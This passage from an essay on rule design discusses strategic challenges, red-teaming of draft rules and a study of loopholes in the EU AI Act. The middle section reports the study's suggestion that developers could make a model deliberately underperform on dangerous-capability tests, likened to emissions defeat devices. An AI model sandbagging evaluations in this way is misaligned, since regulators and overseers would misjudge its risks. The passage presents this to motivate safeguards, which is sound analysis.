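Automatic suspension also encourages strategic challenges. A company that would gain 50 from delaying a rival's project by a month would be willing to lose a stake of 10. A larger stake would deter it, but would also shut out the bus riders. A better rule would suspend a proposal only after a quick check that the challenge has some merit, and would set a deadline for the final decision.

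Proposers can also abuse the process. A proposer's friend could bring a deliberately weak challenge and lose, making the proposal appear to have passed a hard test. That appearance would be worth more than the lost stake. A failed challenge should therefore not prevent someone else from bringing a better one.

### Attacking a rule before it applies

An institution can also invite people to attack a new constraint list before proposers can exploit it. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, tried this on the European Union's AI Act when only some of its duties had begun to apply. They looked for forms of creative compliance that would save a company money. By one estimate they cite, compliance could add as much as 17% to the cost of developing an AI system.

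They sorted the strategies by whether a company escapes the Act entirely, uses an exemption, or moves into a less regulated category.

| Aim | Example | Why the harm remains |
|---|---|---|
| Escape the Act | Have a person approve an AI system's advice, then argue that the system has no autonomy | People tend to rely too much on such advice |
| Use an exemption | Label commercial work as scientific research | Data from the research can leak into products |
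| Change category | Train a large model, then use it to produce a smaller one below the threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations | The small model may be nearly as capable |

Yew and colleagues also suggest that a developer could make a model deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, as Volkswagen fitted cars with devices that cut emissions during testing. To prevent such strategies, they recommend clarifying the Act's definitions, writing technical standards and having independent assessors judge risk instead of the companies.

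These academics were working out what companies might do, and had little evidence that any had done it yet. They relied partly on older cases, such as seed producers who responded to European rules on genetic modification by using radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that the rules did not cover. Courts may reject some of the strategies for avoiding the AI Act. People who work on avoiding rules for a living would have a better idea of which strategies clients would pay for.

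A government could hire such people to attack a draft, but they might keep their best finds for clients. Suppose it offers £1 million for each serious loophole, and an adviser could earn £3 million by selling the loophole as a scheme after the rule takes effect. If nobody else is likely to find it, she will stay quiet. If there is a probability q that someone else will report it first, keeping the secret is worth only

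(1 − q) × £3 million,

and she does better to report it once q exceeds two thirds.

Language models could raise that probability, given how many real amendments they anticipated in SocioHack. If the government runs a similar search on every draft, advisers will have less reason to keep the more obvious loopholes to themselves, because they can expect the search to find them. Someone would still have to check the results. Publishing a draft also lets people who want to exploit the rule start searching early, but they would otherwise get the text when the rule took effect, and it would be harder to fix then.
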